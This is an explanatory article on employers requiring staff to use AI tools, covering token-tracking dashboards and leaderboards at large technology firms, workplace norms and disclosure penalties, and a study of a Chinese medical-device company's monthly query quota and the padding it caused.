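# Required Use of AI at Work and Changing Professional Norms about AI Assistance

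## What counts as required AI use, and what is a professional norm?

Required use of AI at work means that staff must use artificial intelligence tools to keep their standing, their pay or their jobs. The tools are nearly always generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, which write text or computer code, summarise documents, make images and answer questions. At first, many employers allowed these tools without requiring them, and some banned them. Since 2025, a growing number have expected staff to use them, counted how often they do, and graded them on it. Experiments over the same period have found that people often trust a colleague less, and rate the same work lower, once they learn that the colleague used AI. An employee's manager may therefore ask for more AI use even though a client would rather not hear of any.

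*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI as end-user tools that use deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on examples) and large amounts of data to create outputs in response to a user's prompts. It defines knowledge work as complex, non-routine labour that requires a high level of expertise and problem-solving fitted to the case. The researchers looked for knowledge workers in fields where expertise comes mainly from formal education, such as law and data science; in fields where the problems change with each client, such as management and the creative industries; and in research and development. The category has vague boundaries, since teachers and shop managers also do some knowledge work, but it clearly includes programming, journalism, consulting and ordinary office work.

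### From permission to dismissal

An AI mandate is an employer's rule or stated expectation that staff use AI tools, backed by tracking, reviews, promotion, fines or dismissal. A chief executive's remark at a staff meeting that everybody ought to try AI becomes a mandate only when someone checks whether staff use it and the result has consequences for them.

Employers put different degrees of pressure on workers to use AI, ranked here by what a worker risks by not using it. Permission is the lowest degree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Americans are using AI at work* describes a 70-year-old Home Depot employee in Florida who consults an AI assistant on his own phone about once an hour to answer customers' questions about electrical supplies. The company neither asked him to do this nor tried to stop him. The next degree is encouragement, where leaders praise AI, buy licences and ask in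 meetings who has tried it, but a person who declines breaks no rule. With compulsory training, the employer can insist only on attendance, and a worker can go back to the old way of doing things the same afternoon.

A usage target removes that option by requiring a set amount of AI use, such as a number of queries or tokens per month. A token is the unit by which AI companies meter and bill their models. It is about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word memo is some 4,000 tokens. Targets need tracking software, and they invite gaming, in which employees raise the measured number without doing the useful work it was meant to track. A stronger form of requirement is grading in performance reviews, where a manager rates an employee's AI use alongside everything else, so that it can affect a bonus or a raise. In the strongest form, the employer makes AI use a condition of promotion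 or of keeping the job.

Firms can skip some of these steps. A company can include AI use in its performance reviews without ever setting a target, and a vague grade may well worry people more than a low, precise quota. Pressure also varies within a firm. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 918 employed Americans, found that 36% of senior leaders had official AI tools they were expected to use, compared with 19% of staff who managed no one.

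The share of workers counted as required to use AI depends a lot on how the question is worded. SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 6% of US workers had an employer that required AI and 5% had one that prohibited it, while 34% said it was optional and 55% had no official policy. The poll dates from July and covered 1,686 workers and students, according to Quasa's *Survey* (2026). Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026) gives similar figures, with 6% required and 2% prohibited. The Omni Calculator poll found a similarly low 4% who chose the answer "I am told I must use it", while 26% reported strong encouragement without a rule. But 22% in the same poll said they had official tools they were expected to use, more than five times as many as said they must use AI. The expected share was higher still in a survey of 1,047 full-time professionals by the hiring platform Howdy,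 reported by Macao News, in which 51% were officially expected to use AI and another 24% were unofficially expected to.

An expectation counts as a mandate only if something backs it, and none of these published results separates training from targets or reviews. The share of workers under an AI mandate is therefore probably above the 4 to 6% who choose the word "required", but these results don't show how far above. The low figures cover workers in shops, hospitals and schools as well as offices, whereas Howdy surveyed only professionals.

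### Use, adoption and compulsion

The best regular figures on AI use at work in the United States come from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on surveys of random samples of employees. In August 2026, 16% of employees used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put the same figures for August 2025 at 10%, 23% and 45%, so daily use grew proportionally faster over the following year than the share of employees who use AI at all. In 2023, when Gallup began asking, 21% used it at least occasionally. Daily use also varied by industry, at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% everywhere else.

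Europe's broadest figure comes from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, based on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed the survey and found that 12% of workers used generative AI in their jobs. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the figure is older than Gallup's 53%, and the difference between them doesn't show that Europe is that far behind.

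All of these figures are self-reported. SurveyMonkey and Omni Calculator both put daily use at 29%, nearly double Gallup's rate. Omni Calculator recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and people who sign up for online studies may be more likely to use AI. Surveys could also undercount use if people underreport it. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), about 60% of 338 university students said they used AI, but the students estimated that 90% of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to embarrassment, although KQED points out that the students may also have overestimated their peers' use. It is uncertain whether employees underreport in the same way, and those whose employers reward AI use have a reason to overreport it.

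People who write about AI at work often confuse workers' use of AI, employers' adoption of it, and requirements to use it. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from the 41% reported for February in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026). Only 26% said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for these tools. The 49% reflects what employees have noticed, and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) found that one in five were unsure whether their organisation had integrated AI.

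Some people use AI that their employer never provided, like the Home Depot employee with his own phone, and many others don't use the tools their employer provides. In organisations that make AI tools available, Gallup (2026) found that 67% of leaders used AI a few times a week or more, against 46% of individual contributors. Still, use and adoption rise together. Henseke compared workers' answers with official statistics on firms, by industry and country, and found a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports that 76% of employed users with an employer-paid subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, against 38% of those on free versions, but it is unclear whether the subscriptions led to the use or keen users got the subscriptions. Roughly half of employees report that their employer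 has adopted AI and about one in twenty reports a requirement to use it, so most employers that have adopted AI evidently don't require its use.

### What people do and what they approve of

A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group shares, and a professional norm is one to which members of an occupation or workplace hold each other. Some professional norms are in codes of conduct, but most are unwritten. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argued that researchers had been confusing two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and it influences others because they take common behaviour as evidence of what is sensible. An injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences others through the prospect of praise or punishment. Both kinds depend on a person's beliefs about the group, which can be wrong.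 Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, illustrate the difference with an online meeting. The descriptive norm might be that everybody has the camera on, while the injunctive norm is how the others would judge somebody who switched it off.

What people commonly do can conflict with what they approve of. In a hospital car park, Cialdini and his co-authors found that people followed whichever norm they were paying attention to. Visitors returning to their cars found a handbill under the windscreen wiper and no bin nearby. Hardly anyone approves of littering, yet 41% dropped the handbill when the researchers had littered the floor beforehand, compared with 11% when the floor was clean. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%.

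Suppose all ten people in an office draft their reports with a chatbot, but nobody mentions it. When a new colleague says in a meeting that ChatGPT wrote her first draft, there is a pause, and at the next meeting she keeps quiet too. The office has an injunctive norm against admitting AI use, even though everyone uses it. The silence also distorts the descriptive norm, because each person sees only the others' finished reports and may assume they wrote them without AI.

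Some workers are reluctant to disclose that they use AI. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) does not "tend to tell people" about using it for emails, and another would probably be ashamed to admit it. Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers, some of whom saw their ability to remove the telltale signs of AI from a text as proof of their own expertise. Workplace norms can also favor AI. A lecturer in the *Ownership* study would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because they "are in love with AI".

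Disclosure here means telling a manager, client, reader or colleague that one used AI in a piece of work. The AI-use penalty is the resulting loss of trust, rated competence or reward. In a study by the software company Atlassian, *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, 94% of knowledge workers had used AI in the past month, and nearly 80% were open about it with managers and peers. But colleagues rated people who disclosed AI use lower than people who did not mention it.

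Much of the evidence on such judgements comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short scene and all answer the same questions. Researchers randomly vary one or more details of the scene between participants, so they can attribute differences in the answers to those details, although the answers concern an imagined situation. Many of these studies report their results as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores. For example, if ratings typically spread 10 points around their average, a gap of 5 points is a d of 0.5. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

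Kornowicz and colleagues studied norms with a vignette. British participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis with help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool. They read which option their superior or their colleagues usually chose, whether they themselves had followed this custom, and that the client was disappointed with the report. Participants reported more regret when they had gone against the custom and when they had relied on AI, but the extra regret over AI was smaller where AI was the usual choice. Whether the superior or the colleagues set the example made no significant difference. These findings concern descriptive norms, meaning what people usually do, because participants read nothing about what anyone at the firm approved of. An employer with a mandate can change what people do fairly quickly, but it cannot order them to approve.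 Normalisation, the process by which AI use stops being treated as unusual or in need of explanation, requires both common use and approval.

### Pluralistic ignorance

People can also imagine disapproval that doesn't exist. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others accept it. In the office of ten, each person might think AI use is acceptable but wrongly believe that the other nine disapprove. Kormos, Lengyel and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Disapproval* that the mistake persists because each person hides an opinion they think is unusual, so nobody hears anything that would correct it.

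Paternity leave in Japan is a well-documented workplace case. Over 60% of men in their twenties to forties wanted to take it, but as of 2017 the share who did had never passed 3%. *I Want to but I Won't* (Miyajima and Yamaguchi, 2017) examined why. In a survey of 299 married men whose employers offered leave, respondents overestimated how hostile other men were to it. Among the men who favoured leave, those who thought others opposed it wanted it as much as the rest but were less willing to take it. A second survey of 425 men gave the same result.

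People can misjudge their colleagues' views even when they work alongside them. Kormos and colleagues asked 1,226 people in Hungary about teachers with visible tattoos, and in every group respondents were more accepting than they believed teachers in general to be. The gap was smallest among practising teachers, who can observe their colleagues every day, but it was still present.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey and three laboratory experiments, each with about 250 to 310 people. Participants consistently underestimated how favourably others regard AI, and this lowered their own intention to adopt it. The effects were medium-sized.

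Workers who fear being marked down for using AI may be right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) asked workers who had been through an assessment that took their AI use into account to score 20 real profiles of other workers. Each profile gave a worker's accuracy and reliance on AI in an earlier job, and the scorers earned money for predicting who would do well in the next one. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. The scorers may have been guessing at skill rather than expressing disapproval, but this makes little difference to the worker with the lower score. Colleagues could end the silence about AI use by talking to each other if the disapproval is imaginary, but workers who keep quiet because evaluators do mark them down have judged their situation correctly.

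## Which employers require AI use, and how do they enforce it?

The first AI mandates to draw wide attention came from the heads of technology companies in the spring of 2025. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo in late March and posted it on X in April. Fortune (2025) reported that teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Shopify also planned to add questions about AI to its performance and peer reviews.

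In April, Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told his 900 employees that the company would stop using contractors for work that AI could handle, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*. Duolingo would also look for AI skills in applicants, consider AI use in performance reviews, and hire people only where it could not automate the work. Its chief engineering officer, Natalie Glance, advised engineers to try AI first on every task and spend 10% of their time experimenting with it. Many users threatened to quit the app. Three weeks later, von Ahn wrote that he did not see AI as replacing his employees and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before.

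Other chief executives made similar demands with weaker enforcement. Aaron Levie of the cloud storage company Box wanted to train staff in AI and have them automate the tasks that slow their work. He described no penalty for anyone who held back, which makes his policy closer to encouragement than to a mandate. Micha Kaufman of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, spent three hours telling 250 workers that he expected them to double or triple their output. Wade Foster of the automation company Zapier announced that every new hire must be fluent in AI, but this rule did not apply to existing employees.

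The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Google had no AI mandate in mid-2025, although it expected employees to work in the most efficient way, including with AI. Accounts of Microsoft differ. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* lists it with Shopify among the companies that require AI use, but eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* reported in February 2026 that neither Microsoft nor Google had formally tied AI use to reviews. Both accounts could be right, since a company can require AI use and leave managers to monitor it informally.

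### From memos to performance reviews

In November 2025, Meta's head of people, Janelle Gale, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in their performance reviews from 2026. According to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025), it would not affect the 2025 reviews, but Meta encouraged staff to include their AI achievements in their self-assessments. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that Meta also promised to reward people who made exceptional use of AI in their own work or to improve their team's performance.

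In January 2026 Meta announced a new review system called Checkpoint, which sorts workers into four categories with different bonus multipliers, according to Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the best performers can receive a bonus of 200% or more. By February AI use was also influencing promotions. Some employees described in the eWeek article saw this as micromanagement, and worried that it would penalise specialists whose work didn't suit the tools and experienced people with their own methods.

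Meta says it grades impact rather than usage. A spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told IT Brew that the company bases reviews on the "impact generated by these tools". An engineer who runs an AI assistant all day without producing better work would do well under a token quota but badly under Meta's stated rule. The distinction matters much less for an engineer who does excellent work without AI. That engineer has no AI-driven impact to report, so a manager who grades it is still partly grading whether the engineer used the tools.

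The consulting firm Accenture tied senior staff's eligibility for promotion to their use of AI, according to a leaked memo reported by IT Brew. Amazon set a target of having over 80% of its developers use AI every week, according to Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*. One engineer can ignore the tools without making Amazon miss such a target, but a manager whose team falls short has a reason to find out who isn't using them.

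### How tracking works

Employers need little new technology to track AI use. Billing by the token already records use, and staff often reach the tools through a company account, so the employer can see how much each person used. Dashboards chart this use by person or team. Leaderboards rank people by it, which adds pressure to avoid being seen near the bottom. Some employers also set a minimum, and managers can consult any of these numbers when they write performance reviews.

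Salesforce, a business software company, has set a minimum amount it expects employees to spend on AI. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, a small program on employees' Macs showed their own AI spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to the expected minimum. At one point in spring 2026, that minimum was $100 for the coding tool Claude Code and $70 for a rival, Cursor. A separate website let anyone look up a colleague's spending. Salesforce also had monthly maximums of $250 and $170, but engineers could exceed them by pressing a button, and some departments had their maximum removed.

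Since January 2026, an internal Microsoft dashboard has shown the company's heaviest token users. Other Microsoft dashboards track the percentage of code written by AI. Gergely found engineers of the highest rank among the top five token users, although people at that level had previously written little code. He also found vice-presidents among the top 20, although many of them spend most of the day in meetings. Perhaps AI has brought senior people back to programming, but the ranking alone can't confirm this because token counts don't measure whether the resulting software is useful.

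Meta's best-known leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", was unofficial. An employee built it from company data on more than 85,000 colleagues and named it after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Over 30 days, total use passed 60 trillion tokens, or about 700 million per employee, and Munis reports 281 billion for the heaviest user. A short prompt takes about 30 tokens, so nobody could reach that figure by typing questions. Reaching it requires AI agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and call the model again at each one, often for hours unsupervised.

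Munis calculates that the top user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Gergely puts the total cost at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks it could still exceed $100 million after the discount Meta presumably gets. The leaderboard went offline in April, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. Meta told Fortune that the employee took it down without being asked. The company kept a separate official dashboard for software engineers.

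Shopify built a token leaderboard in 2025, the earliest Gergely knows of, and has had less trouble with it. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, looks into why the top spenders spend so much, which makes it embarrassing to spend heavily without useful results. Shopify later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to stop people competing on it, and added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending. Thawar also learned more from looking at who had the highest cost per token than at who used the most tokens, because the people with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work.

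### The retreat from usage counts

In the spring of 2026, heavy token use was still a mark of status. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive, which he called "easy money". Engineers called using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing", and in May Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was excited to see what start-ups would do with it. Both Huang and Altman stood to gain from heavy token use, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on and OpenAI sells tokens.

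Heavy AI use then became expensive for some employers. *Meta caps employee AI usage* (The State of AI), citing The Information, reports that Uber and the software company ServiceNow used up their annual budgets for Anthropic's tools within the first few months of 2026. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites an Axios report that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in a single month after it failed to limit its employees' use. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain told the Associated Press in July that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (*A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades*, carried by ABC News). She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, which comes to $4 million a month and, at the rate she described, would reach $32 million a month half a year later.

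Amazon scrapped its leaderboard, Kirorank, in May. It ranked staff by their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI-assisted programming platform, and some had given AI agents unnecessary tasks to climb the ranking. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said the leaderboard had been a trial version and never an approved tool. Much like Meta, Amazon disowned the ranking but kept measuring AI use in other ways. It now prefers a figure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code.

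By mid-June, several large employers were limiting the AI use they had recently encouraged. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T restricted some employees' access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and that Meta reined in spending on Anthropic's tools and others. It also names Uber and Walmart. The price per token had been falling steeply, but agents use so many tokens that total bills tripled. Meta also had a supply problem, as the Financial Times reported in June that Google was restricting its access to Google's AI (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). Microsoft set budget limits for its engineers later in the summer, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* called it one of the last major companies to do so.

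For some months, an engineer at Meta could face a cap on tokens and still worry about being judged for using too few. On 1 September, two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company would not judge their impact by adoption dashboards or token counts. Managers were to look at the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese-language report by 龙 that draws on The Information, adds that AI agents by then assisted with 93% of Meta's code changes. When use is that widespread, counting who uses AI hardly distinguishes one engineer from another.

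The same report suggests that Meta's earlier reply was incomplete. Token use and AI-assisted programming had been among several hundred measures in Meta's performance system, and some employees believed that high counts led to good grades. Bosworth had warned them in April that token use did not measure impact. It is not public whether managers ever graded on the counts, but Meta evidently needed a second memo, five months later, to tell engineers that managers should not do so.

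Amazon's guidance of 27 October did not go as far. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers call token counts, adoption rates and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are "disconnected from what matters". Engineers whose work does not benefit from current AI tools should document why and tell a manager, and Amazon will treat this as "a finding, not a failing". But the senior engineers also write that these measures correlate well with valuable output, and that it is appropriate for staff to use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. They advise managers to look at the lowest tenth of AI users to understand why they use AI so little, and at the highest tenth to check whether they deliver more.

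The correlation supports these measures less than it seems to. Good teams may adopt new tools sooner, in which case they would deliver more even if the tools did nothing. The correlation may also weaken once engineers know the measure matters and try to raise it, as the Kirorank episode suggests. The advice to check the heaviest users is a sensible precaution against this. But to an engineer in the lowest tenth, the guidance may feel much like a target. Tilo points out that the guidance doesn't specify whether Amazon uses the numbers in formal reviews or promotions.

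### Requirements without a quota

Employers continued to require AI after they stopped counting tokens. Remote, a human-resources software company of roughly 2,000 people, made a five-hour AI course compulsory and gave staff paid time to take it. Its chief executive, Job van der Voort, told Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO made employee to take a five-hour AI course*, that anyone who skipped it would not be rated "meeting expectations" in their performance review. "So everybody did it," he said. The course is a mild requirement, but many stricter policies lack such a penalty. Van der Voort argues that a company that expects more of its staff should train the people it already has, because it cannot replace them all with people who are good with AI.

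Managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast grade staff on AI by the value they create and whether they have rethought their work, and give no credit for how much they use AI or how much time it saves them. Tim Seamans, the company's vice-president for AI acceleration, described the system to Stoller in December (*Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, 2026). About half of employees have set "AI growth goals", such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents. Bonuses depend partly on company-wide results that do not formally require AI, although Seamans calls them "almost unachievable" without it. Employees who don't adopt what he calls an "AI-native mindset" would tend to be graded as under-delivering.

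Mimecast still monitors AI use closely, through AI agents that send managers regular reports on each employee's use and how efficiently they use tokens. Staff with higher certificates get larger token allowances. Employees cannot earn a good grade by making more queries, which removes the main fault of a usage target. But a mindset is harder to prove than a number of queries, so a worker who disagrees with the grade has less evidence to cite.

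Some workplaces still require employees to use a specific number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to the Washington Post article *Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire* (November 2026). Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reproduces much of it. The retreat from usage counts is therefore best documented at a few very large technology companies, which also had the largest AI bills.

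### Employers' reasons and the case against them

Meta turned to performance reviews to enforce AI use after internal surveys showed that a significant share of its engineers were not consistently using the AI tools it offered. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why workers hold back. They may prefer their routines or not want to spend time learning, and some fear that showing what AI can do will put their own jobs at risk. A mandate can get people past the effort of starting. When a medical-device company required 200 queries a month, first-time use rose, but many of the queries were of little use.

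But a quota does nothing to ease workers' fear of losing their jobs, and may make it worse. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University told the Post that workers start to ask what they are getting out of it. A report he co-wrote found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and find ways to meet the requirement mindlessly. He recommends presenting AI as a chance to gain skills, and letting workers experiment and share what they find. Employers could do more of this. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week, yet only 36% of employees in organisations with AI strongly agreed. Part of the link may arise because managers are probably more supportive of AI in teams where it already works well.

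Of the reasons chief executives give for requiring AI, competition is the one they state most dramatically. Kaufman told Fiverr's staff that those who did not master AI would lose value in the industry and be "doomed", while Amazon's engineers write more soberly of a risk of "being left behind". Joshua Brown, head of security at the firm Spektrum Labs, told IT Brew that the pressure on staff comes partly from companies' fear of missing out. A company has good reason to worry if AI makes a rival faster, but it needs to match the rival's results, not its token count. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* accordingly advises companies to use AI judiciously, where Lütke had asked for "reflexive" use. Lütke himself complained in September 2026 of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to sort out.

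The Swedish payments company Klarna reduced its headcount by 38% between 2022 and 2024 while promoting its use of AI. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in cutting costs, and the company planned to recruit more gig workers. Klarna's experience is evidence against replacing staff with AI more than against asking staff to use it, but the Duolingo and Shopify memos linked the two by making new hires depend on whether AI could do the work.

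Employers also want a return on their AI spending. "You want to know that you're getting your money's worth," Brown said. How well this argument works depends on how the company pays. Under a flat licence fee, an unused tool is wasted money and extra use costs nothing. If the company is billed by the token, every query adds to the cost, so requiring more use increases the spending that the employer is trying to justify. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, expects companies that adopt AI without reorganising work around it to miss their return anyway and frustrate their workers. She also thinks AI will spread without mandates as software makers build it into the programs people already use.

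Security specialists disagree about the risks. Roy Akerman of the security company Silverfort likes mandates because they steer staff towards employer-approved tools. Brown expects some people to use unapproved tools when the approved ones are awkward and a good performance review depends on showing AI use.

### How many employers have a mandate?

In a September 2025 survey of 1,295 companies by AI Resume Builder, 58% said they require "a certain number of employees" to use AI. AI Resume Builder is a vendor that benefits when job seekers believe employers demand AI skills. The survey's wording is also looser than IT Brew's headline about "most companies" suggests, since a firm of 10,000 people would count even if it required only 200 programmers to use AI.

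This explains much of the difference between the 58%, which is a share of companies, and the 4 to 6% of workers who told pollsters that their employer requires AI. The news reports cannot resolve the difference because they concentrate on technology and consulting firms whose memos leaked or whose leaders wanted publicity. Several of those firms, including Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Meta, build or sell AI products and have an interest in being seen to use them.

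In a Gallup survey, 26% of US employees said their organisation had communicated a clear AI plan. That figure gives a better sense of how common mandates are, although the question was not about them. It is not a strict ceiling, because an employer can grade people on AI without a clear plan and some workers will have missed an announcement. But a company that enforces a requirement has to tell its staff what it expects, and about three in four US employees have not heard of a clear plan.

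## What do employees do when AI use becomes a target?

Employees who have to use AI can look for work that it helps with, or they can use it just to raise the number their employer counts. The count doesn't show which they did, so researchers have to read what people typed. Gong and colleagues could do this at a Chinese medical-device company with around 9,000 workers and 46 branches, which they give the pseudonym MedTech Corp. They had the text and time of every query that its sales, research, technical and administrative staff sent to an internal AI assistant between March and December 2025.

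### A requirement of 200 queries a month

The company built the assistant on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and adapted it to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. A salesperson preparing to visit a hospital could get a customer profile and a draft pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. The company opened the assistant to all employees outside production on 1 March 2025, but only 14.8% of them had tried it by the end of the month.

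On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered all of these employees, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month, roughly ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target once received a formal warning, and anyone who missed it repeatedly had to pay a fine of RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order brought in many new users. In April, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time, which raised the share who had ever used it to 46%. By the end of June, three months into the order, that share had reached 59.1%. The other four in ten had never sent a query, perhaps because the company enforced the rule unevenly or the fine was small.

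Those who did use the assistant paid close attention to the target. In the average month, 12% of users stopped at exactly 200 queries and only 5% went past 220. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but this rose to 7 or 8% in the last few days. Engineers presumably don't need twice as much technical information at the end of every month, so much of this increase came from users catching up to the target.

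The researchers marked a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person in the same month. They also had a language model label each query as clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal and off-task. They gave the model the person's position, branch and department, but not the date or the target in force, so it could not favour one period over another. Their examples for the model included a clearly work-related query from a complaints specialist about how to respond to a foreign customer's photographs of a discoloured batch, and an off-task query about whether cooking fish in an air fryer at 180°C destroys the omega-3. Three people also labelled 1,000 random queries, and the model's agreement with their majority label was 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

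Under the target of 200, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The real share of padding could be lower, since some people repeat a question to get a better answer or ask an off-task question because they want to know the answer. It could also be higher, because a copy with one word changed counted as a new query, and the researchers could not tell whether anyone needed the answer to a question that looked sensible.

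### Rewarding one task among several

Economists and management scholars described this problem long before generative AI. Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, while Hoping for B* gives examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a mathematical model of the problem, in which an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

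In a simple version of the model, an employee spends an amount of effort *x* on a task that her employer can count and an amount *y* on a task that it cannot. She earns a fixed salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of *x*. Effort also has a cost to her, *C*(*x* + *y*), which depends only on how much she works in total. She therefore chooses *x* and *y* to make

*b* · *x* − *C*(*x* + *y*)

as large as possible. Moving an hour from the second task to the first costs her nothing and earns her *b*. However small the bonus is, she does best by putting all her effort into the first task and dropping the second. If *b* is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, so she may well do a reasonable amount of both. An employer that needs both tasks can then be better off paying a plain salary than rewarding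 the one it can count.

Real tasks are not perfectly interchangeable, so a small bonus rarely makes anyone abandon the rest of the job. But it still shifts effort toward the part that is measured, so the harder the rest of a job is to measure, the more weakly employers should reward the part they can measure.

MedTech Corp could easily count queries, but not measure whether the answers were useful or how well people did the rest of their jobs. Employees could be fined for sending fewer than 200 queries but earned nothing for sending more. Someone with little use for the assistant therefore had good reason to send the quickest queries possible and stop at the threshold, which fits the cluster at exactly 200. This padding takes time from other work and leads managers to overestimate how far their staff have adopted AI.

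### Halving the target

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target from 200 queries to 100 after branches passed on complaints that 200 took too much time. It did not look at the queries before deciding. The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated 100 as the new rule, while others took it as a guideline and waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches that the researchers analysed, 19 switched to the new target in July, another eight switched by December, and 15 enforced the old target for the rest of the year.

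This confusion allowed Gong and colleagues to estimate the effect of the lower target with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the average employee goes from 100 queries to 70 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 98 over the same months in a branch that does not. Queries fell by 30 in the first branch and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the lower target is a drop of 28. This estimate is valid only if queries in the two branches would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers found that a branch's size and earlier AI use did not predict when it switched, and that the branches had followed similar trends beforehand.

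The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. About nine in ten of the lost queries (26.0) were repeated or off-task, and the other 2.7 were work-related. The drop was much smaller than 100 because many employees had been sending few queries or none.

Work-related queries fell by 2.7 on average, but they rose among employees who had never come close to the old target of 200. Those employees sent about 14 more work-related queries and 13 fewer repeated or off-task ones. Employees who had come close in at least one month sent about 59 fewer queries, of which 39 were repeated or off-task and 20 were work-related. Those 20 may have been useful, or they may have only looked like real work and been sent to reach the target.

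The estimated loss of 2.7 work-related queries is also imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14 to a gain of 7. When the researchers allowed each branch to have its own underlying trend, the estimated loss grew to 8.7, although repeated and off-task queries still made up almost three-quarters of the decline.

Employees still aimed for the target after it fell from 200 to 100, and 11% of users stopped at exactly 100. But a quarter of users exceeded the new target by more than 10%, compared with 5% under the old one, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31% to 18%. Even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily in March padded less under the new target, which suggests that 200 was more than keen users needed.

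Gong and colleagues had individual sales figures for just over 500 salespeople in eight branches, whose monthly sales rose by 7% after the quota cut. The researchers suggest that salespeople may have spent less time filling the quota, used the assistant for better purposes, or avoided an end-of-month rush that interfered with selling, but could not separate these explanations.

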